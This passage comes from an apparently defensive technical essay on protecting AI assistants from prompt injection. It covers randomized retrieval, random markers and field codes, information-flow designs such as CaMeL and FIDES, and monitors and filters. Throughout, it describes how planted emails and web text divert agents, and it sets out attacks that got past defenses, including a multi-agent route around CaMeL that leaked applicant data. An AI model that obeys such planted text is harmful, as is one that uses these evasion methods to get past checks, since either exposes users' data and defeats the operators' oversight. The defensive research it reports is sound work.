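An assistant could also draw its documents at random from a longer list of relevant ones. Suppose 20 documents are relevant to the question about parental leave, one of them is the outsider's email, and 20 employees ask. If a fixed ranking puts the email in the top five, the assistant reads it for all 20 employees. If the assistant instead draws five of the 20 documents at random for each answer, each employee has a 25% chance of getting the email. The expected number of exposures falls from 20 to 5, but the chance that at least one employee is exposed is still

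1 − 0.75^20 = 99.7%

How much random drawing helps depends on what the attacker wants. It prevents about three-quarters of the harm if the email sends people to a fake website that collects bank details, but almost none if the attacker needs only one employee's login key to get into the company's network. It also does little for one person who repeats a request, because an assistant that makes a new draw every working morning will almost certainly read the email within a month.

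Random drawing has two other drawbacks. The assistant would miss the official policy in 75% of answers, since the policy is also one of the 20 documents. And if the outsider had guessed the wording badly and the email ranked twelfth, a random draw would still include it a quarter of the time, while a fixed top five would always leave it out. Giving higher-ranked documents a better chance of being drawn reduces both problems but makes the assistant more predictable again.

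### Comparing answers from several draws

Choosing documents at random works better when the assistant does it many times for the same question and compares the answers. In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), a model answered each question 20 times, each time from two documents drawn from the 50 that a search had returned. Another model checked which answers contradicted each other, and the system based its final answer on the largest group of consistent answers.

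The draws favored highly ranked documents, with each document 10% less likely to be picked than the one above it. A planted document ranked first turns up in about four of the 20 draws, and one ranked 25th turns up about once every three questions. The answers from the other draws can then outvote those based on the planted document.

These are the shares of correct answers from GPT-4o-mini on a standard set of factual questions, with planted instructions in one of the 50 documents:

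| Rank of the planted document | All 50 documents read at once | Random draws compared |
|---|---|---|
| No planted document | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| 1st | 30.2% | 60.8% |
| 25th | 55.2% | 67.4% |
| 50th | 49.4% | 68.6% |

Comparing draws recovered most of the accuracy lost to attacks and did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack. It worked less well on longer answers. When two smaller models wrote biographies and the planted document ranked first, they scored worse with this defense than with none.

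A majority vote needs an honest majority. *PRA-RAG* (2026) gives the condition for most draws to be free of planted documents. If K is the number of retrieved documents, ε the number of planted ones and n the size of each draw, then

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b documents from a. With 20 documents and draws of five, 75% of possible draws are clean if there is one planted document, 55% if there are two and 40% if there are three. So a third planted document is enough to break the majority. With draws of two, the majority survives up to five planted documents, but each answer then rests on less information.

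An attacker who can send one email can usually send six, which weakens the defense. It is weakest when there are few good documents, as with a payroll system the company introduced last week, because there are few honest answers to outvote the planted one.

Shen and colleagues also assume that the planted document leads to an answer that contradicts the others. Their planted document did, because the attacker wanted a specific wrong answer. The outsider's email could instead repeat the correct number of weeks of leave and add a link to a fake application form, so an answer based on it might not contradict the others.

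The comparison also comes too late if the model can use its tools while writing the trial answers. With these weights, a planted document ranked first has a 98.6% chance of appearing in at least one of the 20 draws, and an assistant that can send email might do harm before the answers are compared. The trial answers therefore have to come from a model that can't use tools.

### Random markers in the prompt

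Markers around outside text help a model tell it apart from the user's request. But if an assistant always uses the same markers, an attacker can copy them into the planted text and make it look as if the untrusted part has ended. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, proposed picking a pair of markers at random from a list for every request. If the list has n pairs, and an attack still works with probability p after a wrong guess, an attacker who knows the list succeeds with probability

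P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p

With 100 pairs and p = 5%, this comes to 5.95%. Lucky guesses add about one percentage point, and even an endless list of pairs would leave a 5% success rate. In tests with 1,200 attacks on an assistant that summarized text, between 1.8% and 8.2% succeeded, depending on the model. Long markers with words such as "BEGIN" worked best, while the attack success rate never fell below 10% with emoji markers. So part of the benefit comes from clear markers, whether or not they are random.

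*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) replaced the list with a new marker for every request. On a Llama model, the success rate of one disguised attack fell from 88% to 38%. On a DeepSeek model, it fell from 45% to 38%, which could be chance. It isn't clear that unpredictability explains the improvement on Llama. The attack was a fixed text, and the model didn't reveal any markers in these runs. The new markers also looked different from the old ones, which may have mattered more.

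Many attacks don't need to guess the marker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to Spotlighting, a defense that marks text with delimiters, succeeded more than 95% of the time. This suggests that an attack can make a model ignore a marker it has detected, though it wasn't a test of random markers. Ye and colleagues found a similar weakness in role labels.

Markers can also work without being secret. *LTBD* (2026) describes four markers that a model learns to recognize during training. Attackers who knew all four and typed imitations did hardly better than attackers who didn't imitate them, because the typed copies lacked the learned representation of the real markers. The training had included the same kinds of forgery as the test, so a kind of forgery the model hadn't seen might work better.

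### Random names for fields and buttons

Randomization has had its best results against a different kind of attack, which Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) call agent data injection in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The planted text imitates the format in which an assistant receives its data and contains no instructions. For example, the body of the outsider's email might contain what looks like a second email from the personnel department. On a web page, a fake button might carry the same number as a real one, so that an assistant clicks the wrong one.

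The researchers added six random characters to the name of each field, such as "sender", and told the model to trust only fields with the right ending. On web pages, they replaced the buttons' numbers with random codes, as OpenAI's Atlas browser already does. These are the ranges of attack success across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

| Type of data | No defense | Random codes, attacker doesn't guess | Random codes, attacker guesses correctly |
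|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, comments and similar records | 31–43% | 0–3% | 0–3% |
| Web pages | 33–100% | 0% | 60–100% |

On web pages, the defense depended on keeping the code secret. When the attacker guessed the code correctly, the attack worked again, and for four of the six models it worked more often than it had without the defense. In emails and other records, the attack failed even with the right code, so something besides secrecy must have helped, perhaps the added instruction.

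An attacker is extremely unlikely to guess a code correctly. If the codes use six lowercase letters and digits, there are 36^6, or about 2.2 billion, possibilities. The attacker also has to write the planted text before the assistant generates the code, and nothing in the user's request reveals the code. Random codes work where rewording a search fails because planted text has to match a code exactly but only has to be close to a search in meaning.

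The method works only for data with named fields or numbered elements, not for ordinary prose. It can prove that the outsider's email didn't come from the personnel department, but not that the email's claims about leave are false. It can also make a model less accurate. Claude Opus 4.5's score on harmless tasks with emails and other records fell from 81.2% to 74.1%, although the scores of both Gemini and both GPT models hardly changed.

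### Looking less like an AI agent

A website can read many details of a visitor's browser, such as its name, screen size, fonts and time zone, which together form a fingerprint. People's fingerprints vary widely, while copies of the same AI agent tend to have similar ones, so an attacker can recognize the agents and show them a different page.

Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, built a test site that showed people ordinary programming documentation but showed agents a page asking them to prove their identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer. He tried it on a programming assistant running three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and reports that the attack succeeded in all cases. The demonstration was small, and he doesn't state how many attempts he made. Among other defenses, he suggests that agents randomize their fingerprints and blend in with human visitors.

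Randomizing details such as screen size would probably not be enough to disguise an agent. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded seven browsing agents and 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site. A classifier that used only browser fingerprints scored 0.82 out of 1 at telling agents from people, and one that used only typing, scrolling and mouse movements scored 0.999. Several agents pasted text where a person would type it, and all of them scrolled in jumps. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also distinguished six agent systems by how they set up network connections, which a different screen size wouldn't hide.

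A careless disguise can make an agent easier to spot. The agent Skyvern reported the same screen size and New York time zone on different computers, which set it apart from other agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted text with the Windows keyboard shortcut.

It is unclear how much agents would gain from hiding that they are agents. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited 4,705 popular sites with two browsers that differed only in how they identified themselves. Compared with the ordinary browser, the one identified as ChatGPT's page fetcher got the same page on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Most alterations weren't specific to AI, since an unknown bot got altered pages on 2.9% of sites. Only four sites served text addressed to AI systems that human visitors didn't get. One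 was a major news publisher that added a bank's sponsored content. Attackers' own websites would probably not be on a list of popular sites, so these results are weak evidence of how often attackers serve agents different pages.

An agent that disguises itself as a person also gives up a more promising approach, which is to prove what it is. Many sites refuse visitors that claim to be AI agents because they can't check the claim. Anthropic's real page fetcher retrieved 77% of the pages that had refused an imitation of it built by Chen and colleagues. The researchers suggest that AI search services fetch each page a second time as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. This would catch a site like Zychlinski's as long as the site mistook the second visitor for a person.

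### Changing when scheduled tasks run

There seem to be no published tests of random timing for assistants. In principle, random timing should help when planted text stays up only briefly. Suppose an assistant checks a public page every day at 8 a.m., and the page's owner deletes strangers' comments after an hour. An attacker who knows the schedule can post at 7:55 and be sure the assistant reads the comment. If the assistant checks at a random time of day instead, each comment has a 1 in 24 chance of being read. An attacker who tries once a day for 30 days still has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once, but has to post 30 comments, any of which might get the account banned. That makes the situation closer to airport screening, where each attempt also carries a risk. Perrault and colleagues describe attackers there who time their arrival for when screeners are busiest.

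Most people want a morning briefing before they start work, which limits how far its timing can vary. If the assistant runs it at a random time between 6 and 8 a.m., a comment that stays up for an hour has up to a 50% chance of being there when the briefing runs. Random timing makes no difference to the outsider's email, because it will still be in the mailbox whenever the assistant checks.

### Consistency and auditing

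Randomization makes an assistant less consistent. If the assistant draws documents at random, two employees who ask the same question about parental leave may get different answers, and one of them may leave out the official policy. Answers already vary somewhat without deliberate randomness. When Chen and colleagues had models answer questions from two ordinary fetches of the same page, up to a quarter of the pairs of answers differed in ways that would matter to a user.

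Randomization also makes problems harder to find. If a planted email reaches the model in only 25% of draws, a tester who asks the question once will probably miss it. The tester would need to ask 11 times for a 95% chance of seeing it. APT29's random redirects hid its watering holes from investigators in the same way.

The assistant has to log which documents it drew and which markers it used, because an investigator needs this information to reconstruct an incident. But Dorzhiev and Liu warn that someone who can read the logs could work out the markers their system generated, and they recommend adding a secret key that the logs don't contain. A single-use marker is little help to an attacker afterwards, but a code that stays the same for a whole session could still help until the session ends.

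## Limiting what the assistant can read and do

Context scoping means limiting what an assistant may read, remember and do to what the current task needs. For example, an employer can bar the assistant from using outside email to answer questions about parental leave, or let it read the email but stop it from sending anything out afterwards. Unlike most kinds of randomization, context scoping can work even when the attacker has guessed the question exactly.

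The limits can apply to sources, memory and actions. Source limits restrict which texts can reach the model, for example to pages that the personnel department owns. Memory limits restrict what carries over between tasks, so that a line from a stranger's email doesn't turn up in an answer months later. Action limits depend on what the assistant has already read. For example, it might be free to submit a leave form if it has read only the official policy, but need approval if it has also read a stranger's email.

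OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends all three kinds of limit. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a software subscription is about to lapse. The agent may have permission to pay that vendor that amount, but its task doesn't include renewing contracts.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind published a design called CaMeL in 2025. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's idea of using two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to look up the parental leave rules and email a summary to their manager. CaMeL would handle this in four steps:

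1. A planning model reads the employee's request but none of the documents. It writes a short program that searches for the rules, has them summarized and emails the summary to the manager.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the search results, including the outsider's email, where the planning model can't see them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the results and writes the summary.
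4. The software tags each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks these tags against the employer's policies.

An instruction in the outsider's email to forward the whole mailbox has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the model that reads the email can't add one. The tags protect against a different attack. If the employee had asked the assistant to send the form to the address in the leave notice, the outsider could have supplied the address without changing the plan. A policy can block this by forbidding the assistant to send private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

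In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used five models to test CaMeL on systems in which several agents divide the work. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. The test isn't fully independent, because one of the researchers had also worked on CaMeL. The team left the policies in the fourth step switched off, so the result reflects only the separation of planning from reading.

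The researchers then built an attack that got past this separation. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent and the agent that searched the database both kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to a third agent, which handled messaging. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

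Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having agents pass untrusted text to each other separately from instructions, which reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%. Agents completed fewer tasks as a result, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

### FIDES: labeling data

With CaMeL, the assistant can't make a new plan after seeing what a document says. Microsoft's FIDES is more flexible. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how it labels every piece of data with who may read it and whether it is trustworthy. A more detailed version of the second label lists everyone who could have written the data. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, x and y, the labels combine too:

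readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

All staff may read the leave policy, but only the outsider and the employee may read the outsider's email. Only the employee may read both, so an answer based on both may go only to the employee. FIDES also treats the answer as untrusted because the outsider could have influenced it.

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it and shows the planning model only a name for it, such as "email 1". Without seeing the text, the planning model can pass "email 1" to another tool or have an isolated model summarize it. It can also open the email, but FIDES then labels the whole conversation untrusted. Before a consequential action such as a payment, FIDES checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to take it. For messages, a policy can instead require that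 every recipient be allowed to read the contents.

FIDES can also let the planning model learn a little about a text without reading it. For example, the isolated model might read an email and answer only yes or no when asked if it requests a meeting. An attacker could make that answer wrong, but can't fit an instruction into it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with attacks that planted instructions in the data. An unprotected assistant running GPT-4o fell for 152 attacks. Hiding untrusted text reduced this to 21, and adding the policy checks reduced it to zero. The policy checks also stopped every attack without the hiding, but they blocked a lot of legitimate work. These are the shares of tasks completed when there was no attack:

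| Type of task | No defense | Policy checks only | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

So the policy checks provide the security, and hiding untrusted text recovers some of the lost usefulness. Travel is the exception, partly because GPT-4o had trouble working with hidden text. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking tasks failed by design, because the user had asked the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is supposed to prevent when the file is untrusted.

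The zero depends partly on how the researchers counted. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, which the researchers inspected and dismissed. They also labeled as untrusted every type of data the benchmark's attacks used. An employer can't know in advance where attackers will plant text, and a wrong label would let an attack through.

FIDES doesn't stop every leak either. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES doesn't track how secrets affect which steps the assistant takes. If an assistant sends a message only when a contract has been signed, anyone who sees the message learns that the contract has been signed.

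### Successors and further tests

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons like the one in the table are unfair to the defenses. Many real assistants ask a person to approve every action with consequences, while the unprotected assistant in the table acted without asking. The researchers therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks an assistant could finish with no approvals. With o3-mini, an ordinary assistant that needed approval for every such action finished 24.3%, and FIDES finished 50.1%.

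Their own system, PRUDENTIA, finished 59.1%. It extends FIDES by telling the planning model about the policies, so the model can avoid steps that would need approval. It can also ask the user to vouch for a text once. If an email contains ten jobs, for example, the user can approve the email instead of each job.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL by adding checks on its plan before the plan runs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists newer systems that track whether untrusted text has influenced particular details of an action, such as a recipient's address. Microsoft now includes FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents.

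Few outsiders have yet tested these defenses with attacks adapted to them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a small test of this kind on a different defense that also checks actions outside the model. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attackers adapted and 2.6% afterwards. Defenses that rely on the model to resist, such as Spotlighting, did far worse against adapted attacks. The paper also notes that retests of CaMeL and two other defenses on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more realistic tasks, found problems with assigning policies and with blocking harmless actions.

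### What products do

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simple test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three abilities:

- processing untrusted text
- accessing private data or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

An agent that needs to read untrusted content, access private data and send messages should have a person approve its actions or use some other reliable check. An assistant that reads a whole mailbox and can send email does all three. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or have the user check each message before it goes out.

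Google Chrome limits which websites its AI agent can use for a task. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes a design with one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate component that doesn't see untrusted web content decides which sites are relevant. Chrome first shipped a simpler version with only the second list. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) confirms that Chrome still limits the agent to relevant sites, but doesn't mention separate lists.

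These limits would keep an agent that is buying shoes away from the user's bank account, but not from a comment planted on the shoe shop's own page, since that site is relevant to the task. Chrome has other defenses for this, including a second model that receives only a description of each proposed action and rejects any that don't serve the user's goal.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive data. The setting replaces live web browsing with saved copies of pages and turns off agent mode and deep research. It is meant to stop data from leaving, but OpenAI warns that planted instructions can still make an answer wrong. Users can switch it off for a single chat. In workplaces that manage their own accounts, it doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so administrators have to decide which are safe.

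Lockdown Mode doesn't change memory, which has its own controls. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that, depending on the plan and region, memory can draw on connected apps such as Gmail as well as past chats. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Users can start a temporary chat, which never creates memories, or give a project its own memory, which chats outside the project can't use. A separate project for travel plans would keep a false memory about a fake travel provider out of the user's other work, but that memory could still affect every later chat about travel.

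### The parental leave example with limits

In the invented company, 500 requests a month led to 300 retrievals of the outsider's email, 24 cases of compliance and 12 harmful events. Suppose each of those events sent an employee's personal data to the outsider.

If the assistant may answer leave questions only from the personnel department's pages, the expected harm from the email is zero. But the assistant has to recognize which questions are about leave. If it misses 2% of them and searches the mailbox as before, the expected number of harmful events is

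500 × 2% × 60% × 8% × 50% = 0.24 a month

or about three a year.

If the assistant may read outside email but not send anything out, it still retrieves the email 300 times and the model still complies 24 times, but no data leaves the company. The ban has to cover links and images in the assistant's answers as well as email, because EchoLeak sent data out through the employee's browser. The planted instructions could still change what the 24 employees read.

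The ban on sending does not stop the assistant from repeating a false statement. If the email says that leave applications have moved to a new website, and the assistant repeats this in 30% of the answers for which it retrieves the email, 90 employees get the wrong address.

| Limit | Thefts of data by planted instructions | Answers repeating a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 90 |
| Only the personnel department's pages, with every leave question recognized | 0 | 0 |
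| Outside email allowed, nothing sent out | 0 | 90 |

### Regular tasks are easier to limit

Employers can prepare for common questions, as attackers do, and they can also see the logs. A company that knows its staff ask about leave every month can decide once which pages the assistant should answer from and who maintains them, though it can't do this for a question nobody has asked before.

Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark by whether the assistant could plan every step without first seeing what the documents said. It could for 95% of the office tasks and 90% of the travel tasks, but for only about 56% of the banking tasks and 57% of the Slack tasks. The shares may differ in real workloads.

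In another test, Kolluri and colleagues had agents post comments and upvote posts on imitations of Reddit and GitLab, a site for programmers. The agents could plan these tasks without reading any untrusted text. Depending on the model and the site, attacks diverted an unprotected agent 15% to 61% of the time. PRUDENTIA blocked every attack, needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent.

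The right limit depends on the routine. An assistant that summarizes new mail every morning has to read messages from strangers, so limiting its sources would keep it from doing the job. But it only needs to read mail and send the user a summary, so the employer can remove its other tools for that job.

A predictable request can still involve unpredictable steps. An employee might ask the assistant every Friday to pay the bills that have come in. An attacker can count on that request, but the employer can't fix the recipients in advance because they depend on which bills arrive. The employer could still limit payments to suppliers it has already approved, which would stop an outsider from adding a new account.

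### Objections

**Open-ended requests need broad access.** An employee who asks for help planning a year around a new baby may need the assistant to read their mail, their calendar and the web. Strict limits would make the assistant much less useful. Kolluri and colleagues report that such defenses have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running its programming assistant in a restricted environment as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

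Dividing a request into stages is a partial solution. Under Meta's rule, an agent can search the web without access to private data, then read private data with outside communication turned off. The limits also seem to interfere less with the assistant's work as models improve, as they did in the tests of both CaMeL and FIDES. But some requests need web access, private data and outside communication all at once, which leaves a choice between asking the user and accepting the risk.

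**Attackers can compromise trusted sources**, as they do in watering-hole campaigns. If an outsider got false text onto the official leave page, the assistant might retrieve it for all 500 requests, compared with 300 for the email. At the same rates of compliance and permission, that would cause 20 harmful events instead of 12. But a few pages are easier to guard than thousands of mailboxes, and if the chance of such a break-in were one in 1,000 each month, the expected harm would be only 0.02 events a month.

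Employers should decide how much to trust a page by who can write to it. A personnel page that lets all staff add comments is only as trustworthy as the least careful employee's account. Untrusted text can also reach a trusted page indirectly, for example if the personnel department has an assistant update the page from incoming mail.

CaMeL and FIDES also trust the user's own request, even one that a company's "summarize" button has filled in.

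**People approve requests out of habit.** Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming assistant approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's tests, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

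If employees in the invented company were equally inattentive, and their approval were the only protection left after the model complied, about 21 of the 24 attempts would succeed. The original estimate was 12 because it assumed the system blocked half of the attempts. Emails may be easier to judge than programming commands, so the figure could be lower than 21.

Asking users for approval less often should help. With the o4-mini model, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that people also pay more attention to larger decisions. But vouching for a whole email is riskier than approving one action, because a single mistake lets through everything in the email. Anthropic has made automatic review the default on several of its subscription plans. In Anthropic's test, the automatic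 reviewer stopped 89% of the dangerous commands.

Limits on an assistant's actions don't stop false information, and both Meta and OpenAI say so about their own rules. Costa and colleagues note that an attacker could still make the isolated model write a misleading summary. A stricter policy could also require the contents of a message to be trustworthy, but then the assistant couldn't send anyone a summary of outside email.

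Limiting an assistant's sources works better against false information, as long as someone is responsible for the correct answer. For example, the personnel department decides how employees apply for leave, so an assistant can rely on its pages. Nobody has that authority over which running shoes are best, so an assistant asked about them has to read what strangers have written.

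## Monitoring for unusual triggers

An assistant that has to read text written by strangers will sometimes read planted text, but its operator can watch for signs of an attack. Users' regular habits make those signs easier to spot. If staff ask the same question every month, the operator can learn which documents usually come up and what the assistant usually does next, then look for anything different.

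Operators can watch for changes in a source, suspicious text about to reach the model, odd patterns in what searches retrieve, and actions that don't fit the request. A monitor's value depends on its detection rate (the share of attacks that set off an alarm) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that do).

### Changes in a source

Eyeson, the system Alrwais and colleagues used to find watering holes, relied on routine browsing. A company's employees visit many of the same websites for months, so a monitor can learn how much each site normally changes between visits.

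When a browser opens a page, it also requests images, scripts and other files, some of them from other websites. Eyeson keeps a profile of the web addresses, file names, file types and similar features it has seen in these requests. On visit n, it counts the new values in each of m features and adds them up:

R_n = N_1 + N_2 + … + N_m

Eyeson raises an alarm if this score falls outside the range predicted from earlier visits, at a 95% confidence level. For one American think tank's site, that range was 0.94 to 1.3. An ordinary visit scored 1, and a visit while the site was compromised scored 39.

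The researchers tested Eyeson on 23,532 saved visits to sites that had been watering holes, including 1,682 visits during a compromise. It missed none of the compromises but flagged 19.4% of the harmless visits, or about 4,200 false alarms. Varying the confidence level between 90% and 99% hardly changed this rate. Many harmless changes, such as a redesign, are probably as abrupt as an attack.

In the full search of about 61,000 sites, Eyeson flagged 1.7 million of 14 million saved visits. The researchers confirmed a compromise in 4.1% of the flagged visits but couldn't check many of the others because the archive lacked the files. They then needed outside analysts and a search for traces of known attacks to confirm the 17 new watering holes. Eyeson greatly narrowed the search, but people still had to do most of the work of identifying an attack.

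Eyeson checks only requests, so it would miss a sentence that somebody adds to an existing page. A monitor for planted content has to compare the text with earlier versions, which is easy when a source rarely changes. Moltbook changed its instruction files six times in 40 days, so a person could have read each change before any agents followed it. An employer could review changes to its official leave policy in the same way.

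The method is much less useful for a busy discussion thread or a mailbox, where new text is normal. The outsider's email about parental leave would be one of dozens that day. It also doesn't help with a page that an attacker has owned from the start.

### Suspicious text on its way in

An operator can also put a filter between the assistant's sources and its model. The filter is usually a classifier, a small model that scores each text by how likely it is to contain planted instructions. The operator sets a threshold and blocks any text that scores above it, or asks a person to check that text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless text.

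Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built a large test from pages that a deployed browser agent had read. They paired each page containing planted instructions with a copy that lacked them, so that a filter couldn't do well just by learning which kinds of sites attackers use. They trained a small classifier, BrowseSafe-Guard, on some of the pairs and tested it on the rest. They also asked general-purpose models to do the same job. These are results for pages in HTML, with detection rates calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates:

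| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1% | 4.0% |

BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection. It did worse when the researchers converted the pages to Markdown, a simple text format, catching about 94% of attacks and flagging 7.4% of harmless pages. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general-purpose models.

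The project also gives a rare indication of how many false alarms occur in actual use. Over about a year, the browser agent's own classifier flagged roughly 603,000 pages. The researchers added a sample of pages with typical attack phrases and removed duplicates, leaving about 1.09 million. Three AI models then voted on each page, and only 58,036 (5.3%) got enough votes to count as containing a real injection. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, only about one in ten of its alarms would have been correct.

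A separate check for planted instructions can be worthwhile even if it uses the same model as the assistant. Chen and colleagues had 15 models carry out tasks on the attacked pages, and the models sometimes followed the planted instructions. In 74% of those cases, the same model had detected the attack when its only task was to look for one.

Agents read database records, lists and confirmation messages as well as web pages. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on such material from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline. False-alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%. One detector, PIGuard, flagged a message containing only a notice that a password had been updated.

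False alarms add up when a task involves several texts. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless texts in AgentDojo, but this was enough to interrupt 59.8% of the tasks. If each of n texts independently has a chance f of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Even if a monitor wrongly flags only 1% of harmless documents, an agent that reads 20 of them for a report has an 18% chance of being interrupted at least once.

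With thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate, the best detector caught 82% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. PIGuard caught 95% of attacks in a third collection but only 2% in AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on material from the third collection. Liu concludes that detectors work on text whose form resembles their training data. An employer should therefore test a filter on its own mail and documents before relying on published scores.

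Filters also react to particular words. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave five filters 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. The filters flagged between 11.5% and 87.6% of the prompts. For one filter, removing the words cut the rate from 53.9% to 23.8%. An email from the IT department telling staff to disregard last week's instructions could easily set off such a filter.

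An attack in unfamiliar wording can get through for the same reason. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that three detectors missed between 22% and 97% of planted instructions in documents, depending on the detector and the type of attack, and that their wrong answers had high confidence scores. Having a person check only the cases where a filter's confidence is low therefore wouldn't help much.

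A general-purpose model can also act as the filter, but the results depend heavily on how the operator words the instructions. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), one wording caught 11% of indirect injections with a false alarm rate of 1.4%, while another caught 93% with a rate of 18.9%. The second wording also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection, which would make it useless for screening a mailbox.

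None of these filters is designed to catch false information, such as a wrong web address for leave applications.

### Odd retrieval patterns

A retrieval log records which documents each search returned. Suppose a question about parental leave has returned the same five documents for a year, and then a three-day-old email from outside the company ranks first. An operator who sees this change can investigate it without knowing what the email says.

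*BiRD* (2026) found that planted documents were concentrated at the top of search results while ordinary ones were spread lower down, so it makes sense to watch for new top results. *Semantic Chameleon* describes a similar method, which looks for documents that searches did not previously return but suddenly return often. This method has not been tested because that would require records from a system in long-term use, so its detection and false-alarm rates are unknown.

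Some false alarms are easy to foresee. A new official leave policy, like a planted document, should go straight to the top of the search results on the day it appears. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) warns that planted and relevant documents can both lie close to a question, so comparing how closely they match it won't distinguish them. The operator needs other information, such as who wrote the document.

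*Semantic Chameleon* did test a measure of whether a document comes up mainly for sensitive questions:

score = s / (s + b)

Here s is how often searches return the document for sensitive questions, and b is how often they return it for ordinary ones. A score near 1 means that searches return the document almost only for sensitive questions. Of the methods compared, this score gave the most consistent signal. But a genuine page about changing one's bank details would also score near 1, so the score is better for deciding what to inspect than what to block.

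A document that comes up for many unrelated questions is also suspicious. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala et al., 2026) describes a free tool from Cisco that looks for such documents, called hubs. The tool runs many varied questions and counts how often each document appears in the results, giving more weight to high ranks, then measures how far each count is above the median. It also checks whether the questions that retrieve a document cover many subjects. According to the researchers, an ordinary document appears for perhaps 2% to 5% of questions and a malicious hub for 20% to 50% or more.

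In tests on two image collections and one collection of financial texts, inspecting the most suspicious 0.2% of items found 90% of the planted hubs, and inspecting 0.4% found them all. In a collection of a million documents, 0.2% is still 2,000 documents to inspect. Some will be harmless, such as a staff handbook that covers everything from holidays to parking.

Attackers can also make an item that dominates only one subject. The tool's general scan missed these items, but scanning each subject separately found all of them. Even the separate scans might miss the outsider's email, because a real leave policy would also come up for every question about leave and for nothing else.

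This method suits EchoLeak's sprayed email better, but each of the email's passages covered only one workplace subject, so an operator who counts retrievals by passage might see nothing odd. Counting by email or by sender would show that the assistant was retrieving a single stranger's message for questions about onboarding, leave and many other subjects.

### Asking the questions first

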